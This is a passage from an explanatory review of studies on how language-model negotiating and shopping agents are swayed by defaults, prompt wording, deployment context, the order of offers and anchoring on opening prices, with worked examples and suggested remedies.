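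The prompt filled in a number, for example "Your extraction this round: 26." Nothing in the game recommends 26, so a model that picks it is probably following the suggestion. One more sentence came after the number, in one of four wordings. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so sampling noise plays no part in these results for five of the models:

| Sentence after the number | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
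|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 98% | 27% | 62% | 27% | 1% |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 92% | 88% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 97% | 50% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 100% | 38% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

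The last sentence could count as new information, because a model might assume that the system has a reason for its suggestion. It is harder to explain the different responses to the first three sentences this way. All three mean that a number is already there and that the model may choose another, yet Qwen's probability of taking 26 is 27%, 90% and zero, respectively.

To compare the wordings across all the numbers they tried, Montero-Porras and colleagues defined the net pull of a default as

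net pull = P(*d* | *d* filled in) − P(*d* | nothing filled in),

where *d* is the suggested number. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which the model would have chosen *d* anyway. In the order of the table, the average pull was 0.53, 0.70, 0.42 and 0.70. In the second game, players contribute to a common fund that pays out only if the group gives at least 60 tokens. There the averages were 0.41, 0.43, 0.15 and 0.32. The third sentence, which most plainly invites the model to choose for itself, had the weakest pull in both games.

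The researchers conclude that a model's susceptibility to a default depends on the prompt as well as the model. With the third sentence, GPT-5.4 is more suggestible than Qwen (50% against 0%), but with the fourth it is less suggestible (38% against 90%). A single score for each model could not predict both results, even if each wording also had a fixed strength. A firm that tests its agent with one wording therefore learns little about how it will respond when deployed with another.

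The table does not support their further claim that the wording, rather than the model, mainly determines the pull. GPT-5.1 took 26 almost every time under all four sentences, and Llama almost never did. In the game with the common fund, GPT-5.4 and Gemma stayed close to zero pull whatever the sentence. The suggested number also matters. When it was 18, the self-interested choice, Llama never took it under the third sentence but took it at least 99% of the time under the other three.

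The models also had to answer without reasoning first. An agent that works out the payoffs before it answers may be less open to suggestion, but the experiment did not test that.

### System prompts written for something else

A language model deployed to bargain usually works under a long system prompt, most of which is unrelated to the deal. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested whether such unrelated text affects how models divide money. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides $10 and the other, unlike in the ultimatum game, cannot refuse the split. The split therefore reflects the first player's generosity and not its fear of a refusal.

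Eight models played under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were short lines such as "You are a helpful assistant," and four were the real system prompts of the chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The researchers wrote the task in ten neutral wordings and ran each ten times, which gave up to 100 splits for each model and system prompt.

Most splits were even. The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's system prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B much more generous, and Grok's did the same to Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. Claude's system prompt had no clear effect on any model. The result for Llama is unclear because Einwiller and colleagues also list it among the models whose splits did not change significantly.

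A firm that gives a bargaining model a general-purpose system prompt could therefore make the model more generous without meaning to. The experiment does not show which sentences in the prompt are responsible. The real prompts differ from the short ones in length as well as content, so a long neutral text might have had the same effect.

The study also varied the unit of money. Gemini gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", although BTC is only the abbreviation. DeepSeek and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split in every condition. Their stability may be partly due to the game, since an even split is an obvious way to divide $10 and haggling over a used car has no equally obvious answer.

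### The same email from another sender

A test can also change the other party's identity while keeping the terms fixed. Heierli and de Spindler (2026), in *The Same Email, Signed Differently*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write salary requests for job candidates with male and female names. Each model then judged its own emails twice, once with the original signature and once with a name of the other gender. Each time, it rated professionalism, warmth and the appropriateness of the request from 1 to 7, and recommended whether to proceed, proceed with caution or stop.

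Changing the name moved each rating by at most 0.024 points on average, but the recommendation differed in 16.3% of the 1,441 pairs: 2.9% for Gemini, 21.9% for Claude and 24.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates do not establish that the name had any effect, because the experiment did not measure how often the recommendation changes when the same prompt is repeated. A model that ignored the name and recommended "proceed" 86% of the time and "proceed with caution" otherwise would also give different recommendations in 24% of pairs.

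The near-zero averages also hide large changes in individual pairs. In 225 pairs, all three ratings moved by at least 3 points, and GPT-5.4 produced 224 of them. The version with the woman's name scored lower in 126 pairs and higher in 99. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so this looks more like random reversals by the judge than a steady bias against women. The distinction doesn't help a candidate who gets the bad verdict, but it does affect the remedy, because averaging several judgements would help against random reversals but not against a bias.

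When the models wrote the salary requests, the choice of model affected the amount more than whether the name was male or female. In the English emails, the midpoint of the requested range averaged about £76,500 with Claude and £85,000 with GPT-5.4, while the average gap between male and female names was £128. The German emails can't isolate the effect of language, because they were for jobs in Switzerland and the English ones were for jobs in the UK.

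### When rewording makes little difference

Some studies have found that wording hardly matters. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 ultimatum games over $10 with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. If the responder refused, the players could try again, for up to five rounds. In a pilot, the researchers rewrote the prompts and found no significant effect on the results. A modest effect is possible, but the result suggests that not every rewording changes the outcome of a bargain.

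Their prompts may explain the stability. Each included an instruction to be greedy, fair or selfless, and instructions that strong may leave the phrasing of the remaining text little to influence. When both players were told to be fair, they reached a deal in every game. In a later check on newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 made offers to a responder that had been told to be selfless. Without a reasoning step, Claude ended up with 90% of the money when told to be greedy and none when told to be selfless. When it first reasoned about both players' aims, it got 89% and 34%, respectively.

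In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested five older models on opinion questions, which give a model no such instructions. They asked 200 questions, each with five paraphrases, set the temperature to zero and allowed only "yes", "no" or "neither" as answers. For the three most consistent models, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90% of the answers matched the majority answer to the same question.

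A high match rate can simply mean that a model gives the same answer to everything. If a model said "yes" to 95% of prompts at random, any two of its answers would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement between answers to the original questions and to their paraphrases, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three consistent models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored only 0.31, although their raw consistency was also high.

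Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. One researcher checked all the paraphrases, but at least one may differ in meaning from the original question. The original asks whether higher education should be free for students, while the paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make it accessible "without financial burden", which could also cover rent and food. A model that answers no to the first question and yes to the second has not necessarily contradicted itself.

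### Paraphrase compared with deployment context

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of paraphrasing a question with the effect of changing the task around it, which they call the deployment context. They asked models to choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has "cooler people" or a higher life expectancy. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The researchers listed each pair in both orders and repeated each query 20 times.

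For Llama 3.3 70B, tests of every pair of contexts on every trait found a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). The temperature result is what chance alone would produce at the 5% threshold. If the comparisons were independent, chance would also produce 3 or more significant differences in 30 comparisons about 19% of the time. There is therefore strong evidence that context had an effect in this task, but no clear evidence that paraphrasing did.

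Newer or larger models did not have more stable preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models tested, with 33 of 60 comparisons significant, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked poorer countries higher when writing a video script and richer countries higher when they had no task, so a test without a task is not a neutral baseline.

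A second experiment is closer to bargaining. The models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved and animals saved, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The overall ranking was much the same in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96, but for the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. A bargainer needs such a rate to decide when to accept a worse price for earlier delivery, so an agent whose rate doubled when it moved from email to a web form would make different deals for the same principal.

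That last step is an extrapolation, because Trhlik and colleagues didn't test bargaining. Their contexts also change more than the presentation. A video script, for example, has an audience, and a writer may sensibly choose the answer that suits it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. A buyer's agent has less reason to vary its answer, because the buyer's limit is the same in every context.

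### What the stable choices have in common

The most stable choices are mostly those that the prompt or an obvious standard already settles. In the sale game, both sides had stated price limits, and they nearly always reached a deal in every language. The price, which the limits did not determine, varied between languages. Yadav and colleagues told their models how generous to be and found that rewording had little effect. Context made a significant difference in 40% of the country comparisons on matters of taste and in 31% of those on democracy and life expectancy, which have outside measures. An even split is probably also an obvious standard for the models that kept to it in the dictator game.

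A model may break a stated limit, as GPT-3.5 did when it sold at a loss. Llama ignored the suggestion of 26 under every wording, which shows that a model's choice can be stable even when it is left open.

The size of the effect also seems to depend on the kind of rewording. A model can infer how it should behave from a line about who the agent is, a long system prompt or a surrounding task. Adding or changing these often had large effects, while plain paraphrases mostly had smaller ones. Qwen's swing from 90% to zero is the clearest exception, because the two sentences offered the same freedom in slightly different words.

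These two explanations are hard to separate because no study here varied both how fully the prompt determines the choice and how the prompt is reworded. An experiment with the bicycle purchase could vary both. Half the agents would know the buyer's $60 limit, and the other half would only be told to get a good price. Each group would receive the same final offer of $55, either in plain paraphrases or with an added line about the agent's language or identity. If stated limits keep choices stable, acceptance rates should vary little in the first group and much more in the second, for both kinds of rewording. If they vary just as much in the first group, telling an agent its limit will not be enough to make it reliable.

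## The order in which competing offers are listed or arrive

When several sellers make offers for the bicycle, the order of the offers can affect which one the agent chooses. If the agent sees all the offers in one prompt, it can compare them, so picking a different seller when the list is reordered violates description invariance. If the offers arrive one at a time and the agent can accept at any point, taking the first one can be sensible, because the agent does not know what later sellers will ask and may lose out by waiting.

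### Two tests in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested both situations in a market that Microsoft built for experiments. Some language models acted for customers and others for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received priced proposals and paid for one. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The researchers scored each purchase as

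utility = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it did not, and *V* is what a suitable purchase was worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. The agent's instructions were to meet every requirement at the lowest price. The score had no penalty for waiting.

In the list test, the search returned three businesses that differed only in their position in the list. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

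The other test recorded whether the agent accepted the first, second or third proposal to arrive. The models that completed purchases took the first 60% to 100% of the time. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a blog post about the same experiments, gives these shares:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
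| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 purchases per model. That is enough to rule out chance for these five. The 60% figure came from GPT-4.1 with contractors. If it represents 9 of 15 purchases, a model choosing at random would match or exceed it about 3% of the time.

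The list test was probably about as small, and its small size matters more. If a model picks a position in the list 5 times out of 15, its true rate could be between 12% and 62%. So the three larger models could have a moderate list bias even though they picked each position about equally often.

### Did the first proposal cost anything?

Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed "over quality". Their results can show that speed beats quality only if later proposals were sometimes better. They say that the businesses in the list test were identical, but not whether the competing proposals differed in price or quality. First-proposal bias means choosing the first offer more often than its terms justify. If the proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first.

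Another result from the same market suggests that taking the first proposal sometimes did little harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal 93.3% of the time in one test. In another test, where the search gave each agent the three best matches for its customer, Microsoft Research reports that the model came close to the highest possible total utility and did better than a baseline that picked at random among businesses meeting every requirement. An agent that took the first suitable proposal should only match that baseline, unless cheaper businesses also replied faster.

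The two results might be compatible if the agents compared businesses before any proposal arrived. An agent could ask about menus and prices in ordinary messages and then order from the business it liked best. That business's proposal would arrive first because the agent had already chosen it. Microsoft Research instead says the models accepted without waiting or comparing systematically. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would need to control when each proposal arrives and make a later one better.

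The protocol may also explain why GPT-4.1 favoured early proposals but showed no preference for any list position. The search results contained only names and descriptions, so an agent had to contact businesses to find out more. If it wrote to all three, the business at the top of the list might not reply first.

### Lists that show the full terms

List position has a larger effect in some tests where the model must choose directly from the list. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, built from 179 real New York hotels, and presented each task in both orders. A model that decides only on the terms would choose the first-listed hotel 50% of the time. Five small open models chose it 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, fell between 15% and 85%, the range in which Kireyev counts a model as responding to the options.

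That range is wide enough that Mistral-Nemo 12B passed even though it chose the first hotel 80.7% of the time, and the Qwen3 models that passed chose the second about 80% of the time. So a pass shows that the terms have some influence, but a seller could still gain a lot from a better place in the list.

Kireyev's statistical model helps explain when order matters most. In simplified form, the probability of choosing the hotel listed first is

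P(first) = σ(*d* + *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *d* is how much more the model values the first hotel than the second, and *c* is its bias towards whichever hotel comes first. Suppose *c* is 1 and the hotels are equally attractive, so *d* is 0. The model then picks the first hotel 73% of the time, and moving a hotel from second place to first raises its chance of being picked by 46 percentage points. If one hotel is much better, with an advantage of 4, the model picks it 99% of the time when it comes first and 95% when it comes second. The same bias therefore affects close decisions much more than easy ones. That may be part of the reason why Claude Opus 4.8 could choose by letter on the moral dilemmas described earlier, where neither answer is clearly better.

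Product pages add rows and columns. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models pages with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, which let them estimate the effect of position separately from that of quality. For eight identical products, their estimates imply these shares:

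| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, all four places | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Top left | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Best place | 27% (top, second column) | 37% (top left) | 20% (top, third column) |
| Worst place | 3% (bottom left) | 4% (bottom, third column) | 6% (bottom, second column) |

If position had no effect, each place would be chosen 12.5% of the time. All three models favoured the top row, but the top-left corner was an advantage only with GPT-4.1.

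The estimates also imply that, when Claude is the buyer, a seller could charge about twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and sell equally often. Moving up a row adds 1.224 to a product's score, while raising its price subtracts 1.623 times the logarithm of the price ratio. The two effects cancel when the price rises by a factor of e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1. The factor is 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini.

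An agent could have a good reason to favour the top row, since real shops often put popular or relevant products there and the standard prompt did not say that the order was random. Allouah and colleagues therefore also told the models to ignore position, but this barely reduced the effect. The page layout did not cause the effect either, because position still mattered when the models received the product data as a plain text list. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third.

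A model update can reverse position bias. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top. A firm that relied on measurements from before the update would have corrected its agent's bias in the wrong direction.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Qwen3-4B, which leaned towards the last business in Microsoft's list test, also began to choose between earlier and later payments based on their position once Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a deadline. They had picked this model partly because its preferences held up under small changes to the prompt, while those of similar-sized models drifted. Changing the format of the labels made almost no difference, so a preference for a particular label probably doesn't explain the result. Of the 30 models in the study, only commercial ones reliably chose the payment that could arrive in time.

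### When to take the first offer

When offers arrive in sequence, the right choice depends on what the agent expects next. Suppose the bicycle buyer will pay at most $60 and the first seller asks $55. A second seller will reply tomorrow with a price of $40, $50 or $60, each equally likely, and the first offer stays open. Waiting will save the buyer $15, $5 or nothing, an average of $6.67. If a day without the bicycle costs the buyer $2 in bus fares, the agent should wait, which leaves the buyer $4.67 better off on average than accepting at once. If the fares are $8, the agent should accept the $55 offer.

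Suppose instead that the first offer expires today. The buyer gains $5 by accepting it. Waiting brings a gain of $20, $10 or nothing, which averages $10. Waiting is therefore worth only $5 more than accepting, before subtracting the cost of waiting.

When earlier offers stay open, the general rule is to wait if

E[max(*p* − *X*, 0)] > *c*,

where *p* is the best price so far, *X* is the unknown next price, *c* is now the cost of waiting for it, and E means the average over the possible prices. With a cost of $2, the two sides are equal at *p* = $46. Only a price of $40 would beat $46, and it would save $6 one time in three. The agent should therefore accept $46 or less and otherwise wait. This threshold stays the same however many sellers have yet to reply, as long as each wait costs $2 and every seller's price has the same three possible values.

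The buyer now has two limits. The reservation price is $60, but while more replies are due, the agent should keep looking if the price is above $46. An agent given only the first limit may accept $55. If it has reliable information that every seller will ask $55, it should accept at once, because waiting cannot save anything.

A fair test of first-proposal bias would state in the prompt how many offers are coming, that earlier ones stay open and that waiting is free. The second offer would be $10 cheaper than the first in half the trials and the same price in the other half. Each time the agent took the first offer when the second was cheaper, it would cost its principal $10.

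### Signs that stopping early loses money

Bansal and colleagues found that customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them.

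The experiment does not isolate that cause. Microsoft Research reports that Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted, which would lower utility even if it waited for every reply. Longer lists also gave the models more text to keep track of.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem on the selling side. In its setup, one seller bargains with several buyers in separate conversations, without knowing the most that any of them would pay. Every buyer makes an opening offer before the seller replies. The seller then has too few messages to bargain fully with everyone, so it must decide which buyers to pursue.

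The frontier models tended to focus too much on early high bids and missed buyers with larger budgets. Arrival order cannot explain the initial choice of buyer, because the seller had every opening offer before it sent a message. The models mistakenly treated an opening offer as a good guide to the final price. For example, a buyer who opens at $40 may pay up to $45, while one who opens at $30 may pay up to $60.

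Liu and colleagues then trained a seller by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The reward depended on the surplus (the sale price minus the seller's cost), with a penalty for going below cost. The trained seller learned to probe more buyers and earned substantially more than the frontier models. It also did well with bargaining styles and budgets absent from its training.

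### Remedies

The direct remedy for first-proposal bias is to collect the offers before the model decides. Software can hold proposals until every seller has replied or a deadline passes, then show them in one prompt, so the agent cannot accept an offer before then. The deadline should reflect the stopping rule, since collecting offers loses money when waiting is expensive or good offers expire. Bansal and colleagues did not test this remedy, so the case for it rests on the reasoning above.

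A weaker version is to ask the model not to accept too quickly. *BazaarBench* (2026), which tests agents that trade between private individuals, tells its sellers to "compare competing offers before accepting". This is sensible advice, but instructions alone may not be enough, since the "ignore position" prompt failed in Allouah and colleagues' experiment.

When offers that arrive one at a time are collected into a list, their position in the list can still affect which one the model chooses. Shuffling the list stops any seller from gaining by always being at the top, but it doesn't make the model choose better. Suppose three sellers ask $40, $50 and $60 for the same bicycle, and the model always takes the first offer on the list. After shuffling, the buyer it represents pays $50 on average, $10 more than necessary.

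Columbia Business School reports that ChatGPT and Llama chose the first option 63% of the time over 5,447 prompts. When researchers combined answers from several randomised prompts, the figures fell to 50.01% and 50.06%. An even split like this is weak evidence that a remedy works, because averaging over both orders can produce it without removing the bias, as with Claude Opus 4.8's letter choices.

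Raising the temperature can also appear to remove position bias. At a temperature of 0.7, four of Kireyev's five position-bound models still chose the first hotel 89% to 99% of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, dropped to 52.2%, but its choices had almost no connection to the hotels' prices or quality.

The agent's software can check whether order affects the model's choice by asking it to choose between two offers, then swapping them and asking again in a new conversation. If the model picks the same offer both times, the agent takes it. If the answer changes with the order, the software uses a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the cheaper offer or asking the principal. This doubles the number of model calls, and the added expense is small compared with the price of a car but perhaps not with the price of a bag of rice.

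Averaging over both orders can also reveal a preference that position hides. In the formula above, a model that values one offer more than the other by *d* chooses it with probability σ(*d* + *c*) when it comes first and σ(*d* − *c*) when it comes second. The average of the two is above one half whenever *d* is positive, however strong the lean *c* is. With *d* = 1 and *c* = 4, the probabilities are 99.3% and 4.7%, so the average is 52%. But in about 95% of pairs of runs, one in each order, the model will pick whichever offer comes first both times, so averaging takes many runs when the lean is strong.

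Asking a model in both orders also cannot recover a preference it doesn't have. Of Kireyev's five position-bound models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B responded weakly to price when they chose a hotel outside their usual list position. The other three did not respond to the hotels' terms at all, so asking them in both orders would reveal the position bias but could not produce a good choice.

If the offers differ only in price, ordinary code can sort them and will find the cheapest whatever order they arrive in. When Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 sets of products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, it failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time.

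## The opening offer and the final price

When several sellers compete for the bicycle buyer's money, the first offer can win the sale. If the buyer haggles with a single seller, the first number can instead change the price. Anchoring is the pull of an early number on later offers and the final price.

### How the first number reaches the price

A bargaining model's prompt includes the dialogue so far, so the opening price stays in the prompt until the talks end. The buyer bases its counteroffer on that price, and the two sides then move towards the middle. Bianchi and colleagues observed this movement in GPT-4, whose offers closely tracked the average of the previous two, one from each side.

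Suppose the seller would take as little as $30 for the bicycle and the buyer would pay up to $60. The buyer's agent answers any opening with half the price, and from then on each side offers the average of the last two offers:

| | Seller opens at $72 | Seller opens at $84 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's counteroffer | $36 | $42 |
| Seller's second offer | $54 | $63 |
| Buyer's second offer | $45 | $52.50 |
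| Seller's third offer | $49.50 | $57.75 |
| Offers settle at | $48 | $56 |

The higher opening raises the price by $8, although neither side's limit has changed, because the calculation doesn't use the limits. If the opening is *p*₁ and the counteroffer is *p*₂, repeatedly splitting the difference leads to a price of (*p*₁ + 2*p*₂)/3. A buyer that answered both openings with $36 would pay $48 after the lower one and $52 after the higher one. The final price therefore rises by a third of any increase in the opening if the counteroffer stays fixed, and by two thirds if the buyer always counters at half the opening.

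Splitting the difference may also lead a buyer to offer more than the seller asks. Bianchi and colleagues gave some GPT-4 buyers a limit about ten times the seller's cost. These buyers answered the seller's opening offer with a higher price 41% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 split the difference as if this were required, even when the seller was already asking for less than the midpoint.

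### What the correlations show

In the same 2024 study, GPT-4 played both sides of 100 sales, and the seller always made the first offer. The seller's cost varied at random between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. The rank correlation between the opening price and the final price was 0.716. It would be 1 if ranking the sales by either price gave the same order, and about 0 if the two prices were unrelated.

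Bianchi and colleagues took this as a sign of anchoring, but a similar correlation can arise without anchoring. Suppose every seller adds the same markup to its cost, and every sale ends halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's maximum. Sellers with higher costs would then open higher and sell for more, and the rank correlation would be 0.70.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They rescaled each price so that 0 was the seller's limit and 1 was the buyer's. The correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stayed high when they changed the temperature.

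Rescaling can itself create a correlation, because the rescaled opening and the rescaled final price are both calculated from the same two limits. If every seller opened at 50 and final prices varied at random around 50 with a standard deviation of 3, the rescaled numbers would have a correlation of about 0.8, even though an opening that never changes can't explain why one game ends higher than another. This could have happened here, because many openings did cluster at 50 whatever the seller's cost. To find out whether the opening moves the price, an experimenter has to change the opening while keeping the limits fixed.

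### Changing the opening

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this with their benchmark, AgoraBench. Three Gemini models each bought a camera from a seller that opened at $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer made the first offer. These are the average prices:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
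|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Raising the opening offer by $30 raised the average price by $12.50 and $14.80 for the two Pro models and by $5.40 for Flash. The Pro models' increases are 42% and 49% of the $30, between the one third and two thirds in the bicycle example. The table gives no margins of error, so the $5.40 for Flash could be noise. All three models are old, and Oh and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1, only in other parts of the study.

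Some buyers did not concede steadily. In one dialogue, a GPT-4o mini buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, then went back to $480 and agreed. Withdrawing its offers gave the seller little reason to believe any of them.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told models acting as sellers to open above their target price but let them choose the amount. They ran 322 negotiations per condition over goods from Craigslist, with GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 each playing both sides. The instruction raised the final price for all four models, by 26% to 44% of the gap between the buyer's target and the seller's. Warning the buyer about the tactic cut the increase to between 15% and 31% of that gap.

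The instruction probably affected more than the opening offer. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 without the instruction and settled for $2,150. With the instruction, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price rose by $300 while the opening offer rose by only $200, so the seller may also have conceded less. The buyers were easy to persuade to pay more in any case, because their prompts gave them a target price but no maximum.

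Reasoning before each reply helped in some cases. When the seller opened high, the price paid by QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, rose by 18% of the gap, compared with 29% for Qwen2.5 against the same seller. After a warning, QwQ's increase disappeared. Without a warning, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted no better than GPT-4o, but after a warning its increase was 14%, compared with 22% for GPT-4o.

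A large discount from a high opening can also look like success. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 pairs of dialogues between GPT-4o agents and found that in 32 of them the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening, although buyers generally paid more. The score that Oh and colleagues use to rate buyers has a similar weakness, because one of its three parts is

(opening price − final price) / (opening price − seller's cost).

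If a camera that cost the seller $400 sells for $450, the price has fallen by 0.58 of the gap between the opening offer and the seller's cost if the seller opened at $520, and by 0.67 if it opened at $550. The buyer pays $450 in both cases, so a principal who wants to know how well an agent bargained should compare the final price with the limit, not with the opening offer.

### Who opens

Making the first offer saved the two Gemini Pro buyers money, but Flash paid more when it opened than when the seller did. Sellers do not always gain from opening either. In Bianchi and colleagues' main sale game, the seller always opened, with a minimum price of 40 against the buyer's maximum of 60, yet most pairings of models settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4 as a buyer paid 41 on average.

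Who opens has little effect on newer models in at least one setting. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier with nine models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts told each side how patient to be, and these instructions explained 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in the split. Who opened, the models' capability and the buyer's type together explained the other 10%.

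Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, found a much stronger effect in a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader had its own limit, between $0.75 and $3.25, and saw every public bid and asking price. The researchers ran the market ten times each with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. First offers from the side that opened varied widely, while those from the other side clustered around the first quote, even though those traders could have started with a more ambitious price and revised it later.

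In all but one case, the GPT-5.4 trader that went second made a first offer at its own limit, which would have left it no profit. Struski and colleagues call this an extreme form of anchoring, but it may not be anchoring. The trader may state its limit whenever the other side goes first, whatever the opening quote, or it may move as close to that quote as its limit allows, which would be anchoring. The result shows that going second can be costly, though not for every model. With GPT-5.4 mini, the side that opened sometimes offered its own limit while the other side held out for a profit.

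### Knowing the other side's priorities

A buyer might rely on the opening price because it lacks better information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested whether better information helps, using Qwen3-235B agents that negotiated ten terms of a car sale. Some agents received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. Midway through the talks, roughly 70% of these agents' beliefs about the other side's priorities were correct.

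The sellers gained nothing from this knowledge. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 when only the seller had the summary, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Across 123 sales of a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price.

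This is better evidence of anchoring than the correlation from 2024. The permitted price range was the same for every Sedan buyer and for every Sedan seller, so differences in cost could not have produced the link. Differences in priorities could not explain much of it either, because they did not predict the final price well enough. But the study did not assign the openings at random. An agent that starts tough may stay tough, which would raise both the opening price and the final price.

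A number in the prompt may have influenced the agents before the opening offer. The prompt for both sides included a sample message about a truck "around $35k", to show the format of a reply. The sample was the same in every run, so it can't explain why prices differed, but it could have pulled all of them towards $35,000.

### Bargaining in numbers alone

The bicycle example involves only prices and no persuasion, so anchoring could occur without any language. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, either in ordinary sentences or by exchanging only numbers. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. Each model played itself 100 times.

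Removing the sentences barely changed the results. The median price stayed at $225,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, and fell by $500 for GPT-4.1 nano and about $300 for o4-mini. These models' tendency to settle towards the bottom of the range therefore did not depend on persuasive wording.

The study can't show whether the effect of the opening survived, because the researchers did not vary the opening. What they call an anchor is something else. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

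*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*),

where *x* is the turn, *y* is the offer, and *a*, *b* and *c* set the pace, size and timing of the concessions. Their anchor is *d*, the level around which the offers move. Both sides also knew that the asking price was $240,000, so one early number was present with or without sentences.

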